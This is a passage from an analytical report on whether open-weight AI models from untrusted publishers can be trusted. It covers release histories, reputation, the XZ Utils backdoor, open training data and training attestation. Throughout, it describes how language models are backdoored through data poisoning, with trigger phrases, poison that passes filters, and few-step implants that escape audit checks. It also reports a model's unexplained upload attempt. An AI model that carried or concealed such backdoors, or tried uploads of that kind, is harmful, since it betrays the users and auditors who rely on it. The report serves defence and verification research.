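If there are 10,000 publishers with 20 releases each and *p* is 5%, then 500 of them are dishonest. If *d* is 2%, about 334 of the dishonest publishers still have clean records, as do all 9,500 honest ones. A buyer who picks a publisher with a clean record at random then has a 3.4% chance of picking a dishonest one, not much better than 5%. If *d* is 30%, on average fewer than one of the 500 still has a clean record, and the chance falls to about 0.004%.

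| Chance of finding each implant (*d*) | After 5 clean releases | After 20 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.5% | 3.4% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 3.0% | 0.6% | 0.0001% |
| 30% | 0.9% | 0.004% | Practically zero |

Only releases that somebody has examined count towards *n*. If a publisher has released 20 models but researchers have closely examined only five, the buyer should use the first column.

The formula also assumes that each release gives outsiders an independent chance of detection. The chances may not be independent, because a publisher whose hiding method defeats the available tools can use it every time. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the tools can never detect the publisher's method, and a 50% chance that they detect it 60% of the time. The average *d* is still 30%, but after 20 clean releases the chance that the publisher is dishonest is about 2.6% instead of 0.004%. Nearly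 all of the remaining risk comes from the undetectable method, so another hundred clean releases would hardly reduce it.

### Why an unused trigger is hard to find

For flaws that affect ordinary users, *d* can be high, because a popular model has millions of users who complain when something goes wrong. A release history is therefore good evidence of a publisher's competence, for example at making models that resist jailbreaks. But an unused trigger harms no one, so no one reports it, and random tests will almost certainly miss it.

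Ordinary software gives a rough idea of how long unused flaws stay hidden. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) cites research on hundreds of vulnerabilities in Chrome and Firefox, of which only about 3–5% were independently rediscovered over three years. Attacks that exploited a previously unknown flaw lasted 312 days on average, so using a flaw seems to expose it much sooner.

If *d* were 4%, then 20 clean releases would reduce a 5% suspicion to 2.3%. That may be too optimistic, since many of a publisher's models are less than three years old, and experts can't read model weights line by line as they can a browser's code. But testers who guess an attacker's likely triggers could do better.

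After a strange behavior is found, someone still has to show that it was deliberate. Outside researchers thought the attempted upload that Cohere reported, for example, was more likely an accident. If outsiders found 10% of implants and could prove intent in 20% of those cases, *d* would be only 2%.

### A publisher that waits

A more patient publisher might release clean models for years and implant something only when it mattered, such as before a war or once foreign banks depended on its models. Its earlier releases would be clean, so even perfect tools would find nothing in them.

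Until then, such a publisher's record is certain to be as clean as an honest one's, so a buyer can't use it to tell them apart. Suppose the buyer's initial 5% consists of 2% for a publisher that always implants something and 3% for one that waits. With *d* at 30%, 20 clean releases reduce the 2% to almost zero. But the 3% rises slightly, to 3.06%, because the buyer has nearly ruled out one of the alternatives, and further clean releases can't lower it.

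Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled this problem in general terms. When nobody can see a person's motives, that person becomes credible only by being reliable, and it is sometimes in their interest to "cash in" the credibility later. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who study how spy agencies exploit secret sources, similarly observe that in the research on reputation, early trust-building typically comes before exploitation.

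In *The rational timing of surprise*, Axelrod (1979) studied how long an attacker should wait before using a double agent or other means of surprise. Axelrod and Iliev adapted the model to cyberattacks. In their simplest example, the stakes each year are the roll of a die, and the attacker decides how high a roll justifies using a secret weakness. The answer depends on the weakness's persistence (the chance that it survives another year unused) and its stealth (the chance that it survives being used).

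If persistence is only 10%, the attacker should strike at once, even on a 1. If an unused weakness is certain to survive, and using it exposes it half the time, the attacker should wait for a 4 or higher. Rare events matter far more if the six payoffs are instead 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With those payoffs, if a single use always exposes the weakness, the attacker should wait for a 6, according to their formula.

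A publisher's good reputation fits this last case quite well. It can last for many years, one proven betrayal could destroy it, and the stakes might be far higher in a war than in an ordinary year of spying. A trigger already inside a published model fits less well because, even if nobody finds it, it becomes useless once its targets switch to a newer model.

An attacker who wants to be ready at all times has to implant something in every release, which gives researchers more chances to find it. An attacker who waits has to predict when to attack before publishing the model the targets will be using at that time.

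### When reputation restrains a publisher

A dishonest publisher that never finds the right moment to release a compromised model behaves just like an honest one, and that may be good enough for a buyer. Economists have worked out when reputation can produce such restraint. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) considered a chain store that faces challengers one after another. Fighting a challenger costs the store more than giving in, but later challengers see how it responded.

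If everyone knew the store's motives, it would give in to the last challenger, since there would be no later challengers to deter. The second-last challenger would foresee this and expect the store to give in to it too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier challenger, so the store could never build a reputation for toughness.

Kreps and Wilson then added a small chance that the store enjoys fighting. This gives an ordinary store a reason to imitate a tough one for most of the series. In their worked example, challengers start out believing there is a 10% chance that the store is tough, and an ordinary store would fight anyone who entered until only four challengers remained, however long the series was. Until then, fighting doesn't change the challengers' estimate, because both kinds of store would fight. It raises the estimate only near the end, when an ordinary store would sometimes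 give in.

A dishonest publisher that expects plenty of future business has a similar reason to imitate an honest one. But in the chain-store model every challenger sees all the earlier moves, whereas buyers can't see whether a publisher has implanted something. Reputation deters the publisher only if

*c* × *R* > *G*,

where *c* is the chance that people discover the implant and blame the publisher, *R* is the value of its reputation and *G* is what it would gain. If $20 billion in future profits depends on its reputation and *c* is 1%, the expected loss is $200 million. That might deter a company from sabotaging a competitor, but perhaps not from obeying a government that could close it down. Zingg and colleagues have a similar doubt about openness. They think it unclear whether publishing more of a model's components would deter a malicious developer if this doesn't help users establish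 that the model is secure.

*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) showed that a reputation is worth more the longer and more often its owner can use it, and that the incentive to protect it fades as the owner runs out of chances to use it. A publisher therefore has less reason to protect its reputation if it is close to bankruptcy or expects to lose its foreign customers anyway. A credible threat to ban Chinese models from the American market could weaken a Chinese publisher's incentive to keep its models clean, though the publisher would still have customers elsewhere. Reputation also does little to restrain a rogue employee or a foreign agency, because the company would bear most of the loss.

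Reputation doesn't restrain anyone who can easily replace a bad name with a new one, either. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) analysed online communities where people can change identities freely and sometimes make mistakes. They proved that no arrangement achieves much more cooperation than making newcomers accept worse treatment until they have a record. On eBay, for example, new sellers may have to accept lower prices. If a tenth of the members leave each round and newcomers replace them, the community loses about 5% of the value of full cooperation this way.

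Someone who uploads derivative models to a site like Hugging Face can abandon one account and open another more easily than a company that has paid to train a leading model can start again. Buyers can limit unknown publishers' models to low-stakes work at first, which discourages attackers who are in a hurry or short of money. But Friedman and Resnick found that an entry fee high enough to exclude poorer participants may still not deter the richest, and a state can afford to publish models for years before buyers trust them with more important work.

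### XZ Utils

An attacker using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years earning trust as a contributor to XZ Utils. This free software for compressing files is included in many versions of the Linux operating system, and Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby.

According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), Jia Tan sent the project a first, harmless patch in October 2021. More useful patches followed. In April 2022 a stranger called Jigar Kumar began complaining by email about delays, and later wrote that there would be no progress without a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited his work. Another stranger, Dennis Ens, suggested that he hand over part of the project. Many of the email addresses appear nowhere else online, so they were probably fakes meant to pressure Collin. At the end of June, Collin wrote that Jia Tan was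 "practically a co-maintainer already."

By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 they published their first release. The Intercept (2024) notes that, as a co-maintainer, Jia Tan could add code without anyone's approval.

The attack began on 23 February 2024, when Jia Tan hid malicious code inside files that the project used to test decompression. Such files are hard to read, and the project already had many. The next day Jia Tan released version 5.6.0. The download included a modified script that was not in the public code repository. This script extracted the hidden code and built it into the software. In some versions of Linux, the program that handles remote logins loads part of XZ. On those machines the backdoor would have let the attacker run any command without logging in.

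Jia Tan then urged Fedora, a version of Linux, to adopt the release. When a debugging tool started reporting errors, Jia Tan gave a misleading explanation and released version 5.6.1, with a repaired backdoor. An apparently fake user called Hans Jansen asked Debian, another version of Linux, to adopt 5.6.1.

Andres Freund, a software developer, was puzzled that remote logins on his Debian systems were using so much processing power. A failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to XZ and published a warning on 29 March, less than five weeks after the first bad release. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, wrote that only a few versions of Linux included the bad releases, mostly pre-release ones.

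Collin then spent about two months reviewing Jia Tan's changes one by one. His notes on the project's website, Tukaani, describe almost all of them as sound or in need of small repairs. The first change that prepared for the backdoor dates from January 2024, so an expert who had inspected all of Jia Tan's work a month earlier would probably have found nothing wrong. Signatures didn't help either, because Collin, writing as Larhzu (2024), confirmed that Jia Tan had signed both bad releases.

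Unlike Jia Tan, an AI company has a business to lose. Jia Tan is more like an engineer who works well for a publisher for two years and then alters its training data, or an account that becomes known for useful derivative models and then uploads one with a backdoor. Users of a model also can't count on a clue like the one Freund noticed. The XZ backdoor slowed logins because it ran extra code, but a model does the same amount of arithmetic for each word whether or not its weights contain a backdoor.

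### What resets a record

XZ had been reliable for over a decade under Lasse Collin when Jia Tan took over its releases. The project kept its name, so users who relied on its history were relying on Collin's record. Those who checked signatures could have seen that someone else was signing the releases. An AI company signs as an organisation, so its signature doesn't show customers when different people take control of training.

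Whoever buys a company also acquires its name. Friedman and Resnick cite the economist Tadelis's work on trade in names. The prospect of selling a good name can give its owner a reason to behave well until the sale, but customers may not realise that someone less capable has bought it. Cursor's record from before SpaceX bought its maker is weaker evidence of what the new owner would do, though the purchase is no sign of wrongdoing.

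New training methods can make a publisher's past releases a weaker guide to its next one, even if the owners and staff stay the same. *The Moving Target* (2026) compares trust-related test scores across successive versions of open chat models and recommends retesting whenever the weights, the model's size or the method of training it to follow instructions changes. The study does not cover backdoors, but new methods can also create opportunities for tampering, for example if a publisher starts buying sample answers from a contractor.

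A new law or a war can affect every publisher in a country at once. If no agency previously had the power or a reason to order a publisher to alter its models, the publisher's clean record is weak evidence of how it would respond to such an order.

A buyer can roughly estimate how much a change at a publisher should raise suspicion. Suppose 20 clean releases have lowered the buyer's suspicion from 5% to 0.004%, and then the publisher gets a new owner. If the buyer sees a 20% chance that the earlier record no longer applies, the estimate rises to about 1%, more than 200 times what it was. Not every resignation calls for this adjustment, because the changes that matter most are those that put someone new in control of the training data, the training process or the release.

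### Making a history more informative

The most direct way to make a clean release history better evidence is to test old models with new tools. Before release, a publisher can check whether an implant escapes current detection methods, but not whether it will escape methods invented two years later. A clean result from a new scanner on an old model is therefore better evidence than one from a test the publisher could have prepared for. *The Moving Target* recommends that published scores include the test date and the model's hash or release date, so that readers know which version each score applies to.

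But somebody has to do this work. One participant in the meeting that Hamer and colleagues describe complained that nobody really reviews open-source code, even though everyone can. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, would give researchers a reason to look. A dishonest publisher wouldn't want its implants found, so large customers or a government might have to fund the bounties.

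The organisers could also estimate *d* by planting backdoors in copies of some models and counting how many the researchers found. If the researchers found 6 out of 20, buyers would have some reason to set *d* near 30% instead of 2%. That estimate would be too high if real attackers hide backdoors better than the organisers do.

Publishers could help by reporting attempted tampering, unexplained behaviour and changes in who controls training. But these reports make a publisher's record look worse, and participants in the agencies' meeting noted that sharing vulnerability information can expose an organisation to legal liability. A buyer who only counts incidents would favour publishers that hide their problems or never look for them. Buyers can learn more by asking how a publisher discovered each problem and how soon it told users.

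Buyers can also wait before adopting a new release. Some software tools let users delay updates by a day to several weeks so that problems can come to light first. A five-week delay would have kept out the XZ backdoor. It would also help with model faults that show up in ordinary use, but a backdoor in a model is likely to remain hidden if nobody has used its trigger.

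## What open training data lets outsiders check

A publisher's release history shows how its earlier models turned out, but not how it made the new one. Buyers can examine how a fully open model was made because the publisher releases the training code and all or most of the training data along with the weights.

In the payments firm story, the engineer's examples mentioned the firm by name. If the company had published its training data, the firm could have searched for its own name and read the examples instead of having to trust the company, its staff or its government. Supporters of full openness compare this to open-source software, where a user who distrusts the programmer can read the code. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, announced a family of fully open models in *Olmo 3* (2025) and gave greater trust as one reason for publishing everything.

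Zingg and colleagues think the comparison with software is misleading. They conclude that users of a fully open model still have to trust its developer to a significant degree, because they can't tell from reading the data how the model will behave, or confirm that the published data produced the published weights.

### Levels of openness

Zingg and colleagues sort models by which of three things the developer publishes: the weights, the data, and the pipeline, which is mainly the code for preparing the data and training the model.

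| What the developer publishes | Examples |
|---|---|
| None of them | OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude |
| Weights | Alibaba's Qwen 3, DeepSeek V4, Meta's Llama 4, Google's Gemma 4 |
| Weights and pipeline | Spain's ALIA |
| Weights and data | Zyphra's Zamba2 |
| Weights, pipeline, and all or most of the data | Ai2's Olmo, EleutherAI's Pythia, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 |

A developer that publishes most of its training data can still withhold a lot. Nvidia withheld some of Nemotron 3's data because it had no right to redistribute it, and other developers fear copyright lawsuits if anyone can search what they trained on. Even 1% of a 6-trillion-token corpus is 60 billion tokens, which could easily contain a few hundred poisoned documents. Some developers publish a list of web addresses instead of the text, and whoever controls those pages can change them later.

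### What Ai2 publishes with Olmo

Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025 in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, and improved the larger one that December. According to *Olmo 3*, an Olmo developer's post on Interconnects, every model comes with the full training data, the code, the training logs, a technical report and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The main dataset, Dolma 3, has about 6 trillion tokens from web pages, scientific papers and code, according to a press release on Business Wire. Ai2 also released the examples it used for fine-tuning and announced OlmoTrace, a tool for tracing a model's output back to its training data.

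The first version, described in *OLMo* (2024), came with more than 500 checkpoints, one for every 1,000 training steps. Ai2 also provided tools that show which data the model trained on at each step.

Ai2's newest release, from 30 November 2026, consists of five small models with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* reports 1,707 checkpoints, from which researchers can resume training. Other developers also release checkpoints. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a release with checkpoints from six stages of training, so an outsider can see whether a behavior appeared before or after fine-tuning.

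Buyers who insist on full openness currently have to accept smaller models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has almost 90 times as many weights as the largest Olmo 3. Ai2 is trying to narrow that gap. *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) describes a training system, intended for the next Olmo models, that can handle around a trillion weights.

### The comparison with software

Zingg and colleagues compare what users of closed models, fully open models and open-source software have to take on trust if the developer itself might be dishonest:

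| | Closed model | Fully open model | Open-source software |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users must trust | The whole training process, and that the company runs the model it advertises | That the published data and code produced the weights, that the data has no hidden backdoor, and that any models used to write the data were sound | In principle very little, but in practice the build tools, outside components and the reviewers' care |
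| What users can check | Only the model's answers | The answers, hashes, code, data and internal activity, plus parts of the training by repeating them | The code itself, and whether it produces the program they received |
| What a dishonest developer must do | Keep the answers looking normal and pass any required audits | Also hide the backdoor from people who inspect the data, code and weights | Make harmful code look harmless, or hide it in the build process |

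Software users can check a program against its published code with a reproducible build, but nobody can yet do this for a leading AI model. Users compile the code under controlled conditions and compare the result, bit by bit, with the developer's program. This can expose mismatches like the extra script in the XZ download.

Publishing the data still adds something, since Qwen's users have none to search, and the dispute is over how much.

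### From data to behavior

A person reading nonstop at normal speed would need roughly 34,000 years to finish Dolma 3. Software can search it much faster, but there may be very little to find.

The 250-document result mentioned earlier comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and added documents to the training data that contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. When the attack worked, the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The attack failed with 100 of these documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

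Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. For the largest model tested, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data, or about 420,000 tokens. In Dolma 3, that would be one token in 14 million. The experiments didn't cover datasets that large, though, and producing gibberish is a much simpler behavior than writing subtly insecure code. The team also didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

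Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did test that in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned the first stage of training, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents. The finished agents still ran an attacker's command when the trigger appeared, and ordinary capability tests did not reveal the backdoor. With the more effective of two triggers, at least one of 32 attempts succeeded on 13% of prompts for the smallest model and 93% for the largest, which had 4 billion weights.

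But this took far more poison, about 100 million tokens. When the team used only 2,500 documents with the less effective trigger, the attack worked on 1.4% of prompts. Behaviors more harmful than gibberish may therefore need more poison, which would give people searching the data more to find.

It is also unclear whether large models are generally more vulnerable. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), researchers used posts in public discussions to make models favour one name over another. After fine-tuning, about 40% of the effect remained in the smallest models and less than 15% in the largest. But the largest had only 1.3 billion weights, and a general preference may fade more easily than a triggered command.

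Searching the training data can reveal tampering that questioning the model misses. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, auditors who questioned one set of models detected at most 3.3% of the secret loyalties. When an AI model read the training examples instead, five of the seven it rated most suspicious were poisoned. But one in eight examples in that test was poisoned. When the share fell to one in 32, only one of the three examples rated most suspicious was poisoned. Even one in 32 is about 20,000 times the poisoned share of the training data for Souly's largest model.

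Suppose a corpus has 6 billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a scanner catches 90% of the poisoned documents but wrongly flags one clean document in 10,000. It would flag 225 poisoned documents and 600,000 clean ones. Reviewing each for a minute would take one person about five years of full-time work. A government could afford that, but the review would work only if reviewers could recognise the poison. Outside auditors also have an easier job than a filter, because one convincing example gives them a reason to investigate the model, while a filter has to remove nearly all the poison.

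Attackers can poison data in ways that pass screening and still make a model misbehave, as *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports. An auditor who trains a test model only on the suspicious examples might also wrongly conclude that they are harmless. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), 100,000 poisoned examples on their own had almost no effect on a Qwen model, but 500 of them mixed with 100,000 clean examples planted the intended behavior.

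### From data to weights

A dishonest publisher could evade all these searches just by leaving the poisoned documents it trained on out of the published dataset. Retraining the model on the published data and comparing the weights would not expose the omission, because the weights would differ even if the publisher were honest.

The reason is rounding. Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision and round after nearly every calculation, so the order of the calculations can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, it rounds 1.004 down to 1.00 twice and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total of 1.008 rounds up to 1.01.

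AI chips split each long sum into parts and combine them in an order that depends on the hardware, which changes how the result is rounded. Training repeats such sums an enormous number of times, and each step builds on the last, so two runs on the same data end with different weights and different hashes. An auditor who retrains the model and gets different weights can't tell whether rounding or a document left out of the published data caused the difference.

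Few outsiders could afford to repeat the training. Ai2 needed about a week on 128 chips to train the largest Olmicro model, which is tiny by current standards. The smallest took about a day on eight chips, so a university could repeat that run.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) removes the rounding problem for a model with 1.6 billion weights. Its software forces every computer to add numbers in the same order and fixes the order of the training data. The researchers published a hash for each of the model's roughly 81,000 training steps. An outsider can repeat any step on an ordinary computer and must get exactly the same result. Many volunteers can each check a few steps, so nobody has to repeat the whole run.

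The protection this gives depends on how many steps volunteers check. If the publisher had secretly altered 250 steps, volunteers who checked a random 1% of all steps would have a 92% chance of repeating at least one altered step. If it had altered a single step, their chance would be only 1%.

The method made training about five times slower, and the team used a tenth as much data as Ai2 did for a similar model. OPEN-1B therefore did worse on standard tests. The auditing software also depends on a proprietary mathematics library from Gensyn, the company that made the model. Zingg and colleagues think the approach is still too inefficient for leading models. Other researchers are trying to link data to weights with mathematical proofs or secure hardware.

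Even with perfect proof of which data went into the model, auditors would still have to find any poison in it. Without that proof, open data helps most when the publisher is honest. If an outsider poisoned a web page, or an employee slipped examples into the training set, an honest publisher would release the poisoned text with everything else, and anyone could find it. Open data helps least when the publisher did the poisoning, which is what many supporters of country-of-origin rules fear.

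### What openness still adds

Defenders of openness can reply that lying is harder for a publisher that releases its data, logs and checkpoints, because they all have to be consistent with each other. An outsider can take one checkpoint, train it on the published data for the next 1,000 steps and check whether the result is close to the next published checkpoint. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion weights, from its halfway point, which shows that resuming a run is practical.

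A large discrepancy would be suspicious, but a small one could be rounding. Donaghy and colleagues warn that such approximate checks can miss a backdoor because it needs so few training examples. Still, if openness raised the chance of getting caught from 1% to 3%, it would triple the expected loss for a publisher with a valuable reputation. Nobody has measured how much this deters publishers.

Auditors can also start with the data most likely to matter. According to the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), the smaller model was trained on 5.9 trillion tokens in its first stage and about 100 billion in its second. The second stage raised its average mathematics score from 23.5 to 59.8. A small dataset used late in training can therefore change a model a great deal, and it is much easier to search than the whole corpus.

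Openness is most useful after somebody has found a fault. Suppose an auditor discovers a trigger in a model with 500 checkpoints, saved every 1,000 steps. If the trigger already works at the middle checkpoint, the model learned it in the first half of training. About nine such tests, each halving the remaining range, would find the 1,000 steps in which the behavior appeared. This works best if the poisoned data arrived all at once, as a late addition by an insider might. If an attacker had scattered 250 poisoned documents evenly across the run, only about half of the 1,000-step intervals would contain one.

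The auditor can also search the data for the trigger. Cohere couldn't tell why Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing. If Alibaba had published the training data, Cohere could have searched it for the server's address and perhaps found an innocent programming example. Finding nothing would have proved little, because Alibaba might have left something out, and poisoned data doesn't always contain the trigger word for word. Ai2 wrote in November 2026 that independent researchers had used its open releases to uncover unintended behavior and trace where a model's reasoning came from. Investigators would use the same methods to look for deliberate faults.

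Attackers can read the published material too. Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that someone who knows how a developer filters its data can create poisoned data that gets past the filter. A developer could publish its data but keep the filter secret, but then outsiders couldn't check how it selected the data.

### Text written by other models

Even a fully open model can have parts that outsiders can't examine. Developers often train a model on another model's answers, which is called distillation, and they can publish those answers even when they can't publish anything about how the other model was made. For example, much of Nvidia's later-stage training data for mathematics and coding consists of answers that other models generated.

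A model that learns from another model's answers can pick up some of its traits. A fully open American model could therefore inherit a flaw from a Chinese or American model whose training data is secret, even if every published example looks harmless. But full openness requires the developer to explain how it produced any training text it generated with other models. A buyer who distrusts a particular publisher can then check whether that publisher's models helped to train the one on offer, which the buyer couldn't learn from the seller's nationality.

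## Third-party attestation of how a model was trained

People who search a model's published training data can't be sure that the publisher trained on that data and nothing else. Attestation by another party or a device could remove this doubt. The weakest attestations cover only individual training inputs, while the strongest would prove every training step. None of the stronger methods works for a leading model yet.

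### Signed records of the ingredients

A data company could sign a hash of the text it sold to a publisher, and a contractor could sign the sample answers its staff wrote. Buyers would check the signatures. Such records cost almost nothing and work for models of any size, because nobody has to repeat the training. But each one proves only that a supplier delivered a particular file. In the payments firm story, every supplier's record could be genuine even though the training data included harmful examples, because the engineer added them later.

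*ZKPROV* (2025) describes a way to link such records to the model. The dataset's owner signs a description of it, and the publisher produces a cryptographic proof that it trained the model on that dataset, without revealing the data. The proof doesn't cover every training step, because that would take more computation. It is therefore better evidence that the publisher used approved data than that it used no other data.

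### Auditors with inside access

Independent auditors inside a company can read the data and code, examine logs and question engineers. They can do this for a model of any size, and the work mainly takes time. But Zingg and colleagues warn that a government auditor could approve data and code that the publisher never used to make the released weights.

Britain's inspectors of Huawei equipment faced a similar problem. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury in November 2010 under an agreement between the company and the British government. Huawei owned the centre and agreed its budget, but the permanent staff, 39 people at the end of 2020, needed the same security clearance as members of Britain's intelligence services. They examined Huawei's source code and equipment, and the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, approved their programme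 of work. From 2014 they were supervised by an oversight board, which the head of the British agency chaired with a Huawei executive as deputy.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's confidence fell as the inspectors learned more. In its *2016 Annual Report* (2016), the board said the centre had provided assurance that any risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated." In its *Annual Report* for 2017–18, the board could give "only limited assurance" of this, although the centre had done all the technical work required of it. According to Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), the next report found serious new problems in Huawei's engineering, but the board did not believe Chinese state interference had caused them. That judgement covered only the flaws the inspectors had found, so it couldn't rule out a backdoor they had missed.

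The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) shows why inspection gave so little assurance. Huawei's code was poor enough to contain critical flaws by accident, which makes a deliberate flaw harder to recognise. The inspectors also had trouble matching the source code they read to the products phone companies installed. In 2020, ten years after the centre opened, Huawei met the British agency's standard for this matching on eight product builds, and promised to meet it for all the network products it sold in Britain from that December.

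The inspectors depended on Huawei's cooperation too. The hardware arrived late for six of their nine requests in 2020. The accounting firm Ernst & Young still concluded that the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters, but it did not assess the quality of the technical work. British officials then feared that American sanctions would prevent adequate inspection of some products, and advised operators to stop buying them.

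Auditors of an AI model would be in a worse position than Huawei's inspectors, because they can't read weights the way those inspectors read source code. They would also need a reliable way to confirm that the weights came from the data and code they inspected.

### Proof-of-learning

In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed a method called proof-of-learning. The developer saves copies of the model during training and records which data it used between one copy and the next. A verifier picks some of these intervals, repeats the training and accepts the record if the results are close enough to the saved copies. The developer needs storage for the copies, and the verifier needs computing power to repeat the chosen intervals.

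Because of rounding, the verifier has to tolerate small differences, and a cheat can exploit that tolerance. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) presents attacks that always produce a fake record that passes the original check. Proving that a better check was secure would require solving open problems in learning theory. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) also lists making the method practical for large models as unsolved.

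Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tried a different check in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). A model remembers text better just after training on it, so each saved copy should show traces of the data that the publisher listed for the interval just before it. In an experiment with GPT-2, a small language model, this check exposed fake copies made by blending real ones. The main danger with a hidden trigger is that the publisher trains on everything it declared and secretly adds a few hundred examples, which would leave all the expected traces in place. If the additions fall in only a few intervals, the verifier can use unusual changes in the weights to choose which intervals of training to repeat.

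### Re-running recorded steps

OPEN-1B needs no such tolerance, because every computer gets identical results, but its training was much slower. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, describe a cheaper method. Their software runs alongside the training and does three things:

1. At every step, it records a short fingerprint of the weights before and after, and a hash of the data.
2. It signs each record and links it to the previous one, so that nobody can remove or reorder records later.
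3. It repeats a random 1% of the steps and checks the results against the records.

A verifier can check the signed record without repeating the training. In tests, training the largest model, which had 2 billion weights, took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory.

Liu and Sharma's software almost always caught undeclared data when there was enough of it to poison a model. But they had spread that data evenly over the training run, so it affected many steps. A publisher could instead put its poisoned documents into just five steps. If the software has a 1% chance of repeating any given step, its chance of repeating at least one of those five is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. It is unclear whether a backdoor learned in so few steps would survive the rest of the training.

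The verifier also has to trust a program that runs on the publisher's own machine. Liu and Sharma scramble this program to protect it, and assume that the publisher can't copy or modify its code, or forge its behavior. Cryptographers have broken earlier schemes of this kind, so a state might be able to break this one.

### Training inside secure hardware

Some processors have a sealed area that the machine's owner can't read or alter from outside. The chip can sign a report of what ran there, using a key that its manufacturer certifies. PAL*M (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) used this feature to attest training on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 chip.

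The processor first hashes the software in the sealed area. During training, that software hashes each example as it reads it, so nobody can check one dataset and then train on another. The Nvidia chip reports on its own configuration. Finally, the processor signs a statement containing hashes of the model's design, settings, data and finished weights. A buyer checks the statement against reference values from Intel and Nvidia.

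Training software usually reads examples in random order, which would change an ordinary hash of the whole dataset. The team therefore turns each example into a large number by hashing it together with its position in the dataset, then multiplies the numbers together. Since *a* × *b* = *b* × *a*, the order in which the software reads the examples doesn't affect the result, but swapping two examples in the dataset does.

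The largest model the team trained from scratch was GPT-2, with 124 million weights. The extra hashing added 5.6% to the training time when the data stayed on disk, and almost nothing when the data fitted in memory. It added at most 2.3% when fine-tuning models with up to 8 billion weights. These figures leave out any extra time from using the sealed area.

The experiments used a single Nvidia chip, while publishers train leading models on thousands. The researchers left training across many machines for future work. They also assumed that nobody would physically attack the hardware, for example by tapping the connection between processor and memory. That is a large assumption when the publisher is the suspect, because the publisher may own the building and the machines.

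### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a publisher show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In this case, the statement is that a given procedure turned data with one hash into weights with another hash. The publisher commits to the data and weights so that it can't change them later. It then expresses the training calculations as a huge set of equations, and random challenges reduce these to a few short tests that a false result would almost certainly fail. Anyone can check the proof in seconds without trusting a chip maker.

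Producing the proof takes a great deal of computation. The system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) needed about 15 minutes for one training step of an image-recognition network, according to Chantasantitam and colleagues. *VeriLoRA* (2025) extended such proofs to language models, but only for a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small set of added weights. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one step takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At the slower speed, a run of 1,000 steps would take about four minutes to carry out and nearly three days to prove.

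*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) estimated that proofs would multiply the cost of a leading model's full training by about 500,000, so a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion.

Some newer systems are faster because they prove much less. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) needs 131 seconds for the parts it covers of a model with 13 billion weights, however long the model took to train. It proves that the finished model achieves a claimed result on inputs that an auditor chooses, but it doesn't prove anything about which data the model was trained on. Anyone who has downloaded open weights can run that test without a proof.

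Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose proving only randomly chosen steps of a leading model's training. The publisher would release hashes of its data, starting weights and model design before training, and hashes of intermediate results during it. The auditor's devices would record traffic between the publisher's computers so that the publisher couldn't invent a training run. Peigné-Lefebvre et al. estimate that this would add 2–10% to the publisher's training costs and that a working prototype is about three years away. The method doesn't yet cover models that use only part of their weights for each word, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, or the later training that rewards good answers.

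### An attested run on poisoned data

Suppose one of these methods worked perfectly on the coding model from the payments firm story. The attestation contains hashes of the dataset *D*, the training code *C* and the weights *W*. The firm can then reason as follows:

1. The attestation is valid, so running *C* on *D* produced *W*.
2. The downloaded file has the same hash as *W*, so it is the model from that run.
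3. The published dataset has the same hash as *D*, so the publisher has left nothing out.
4. *D* contains the engineer's few hundred examples, so *W* learned to write insecure code whenever the firm's name appears.

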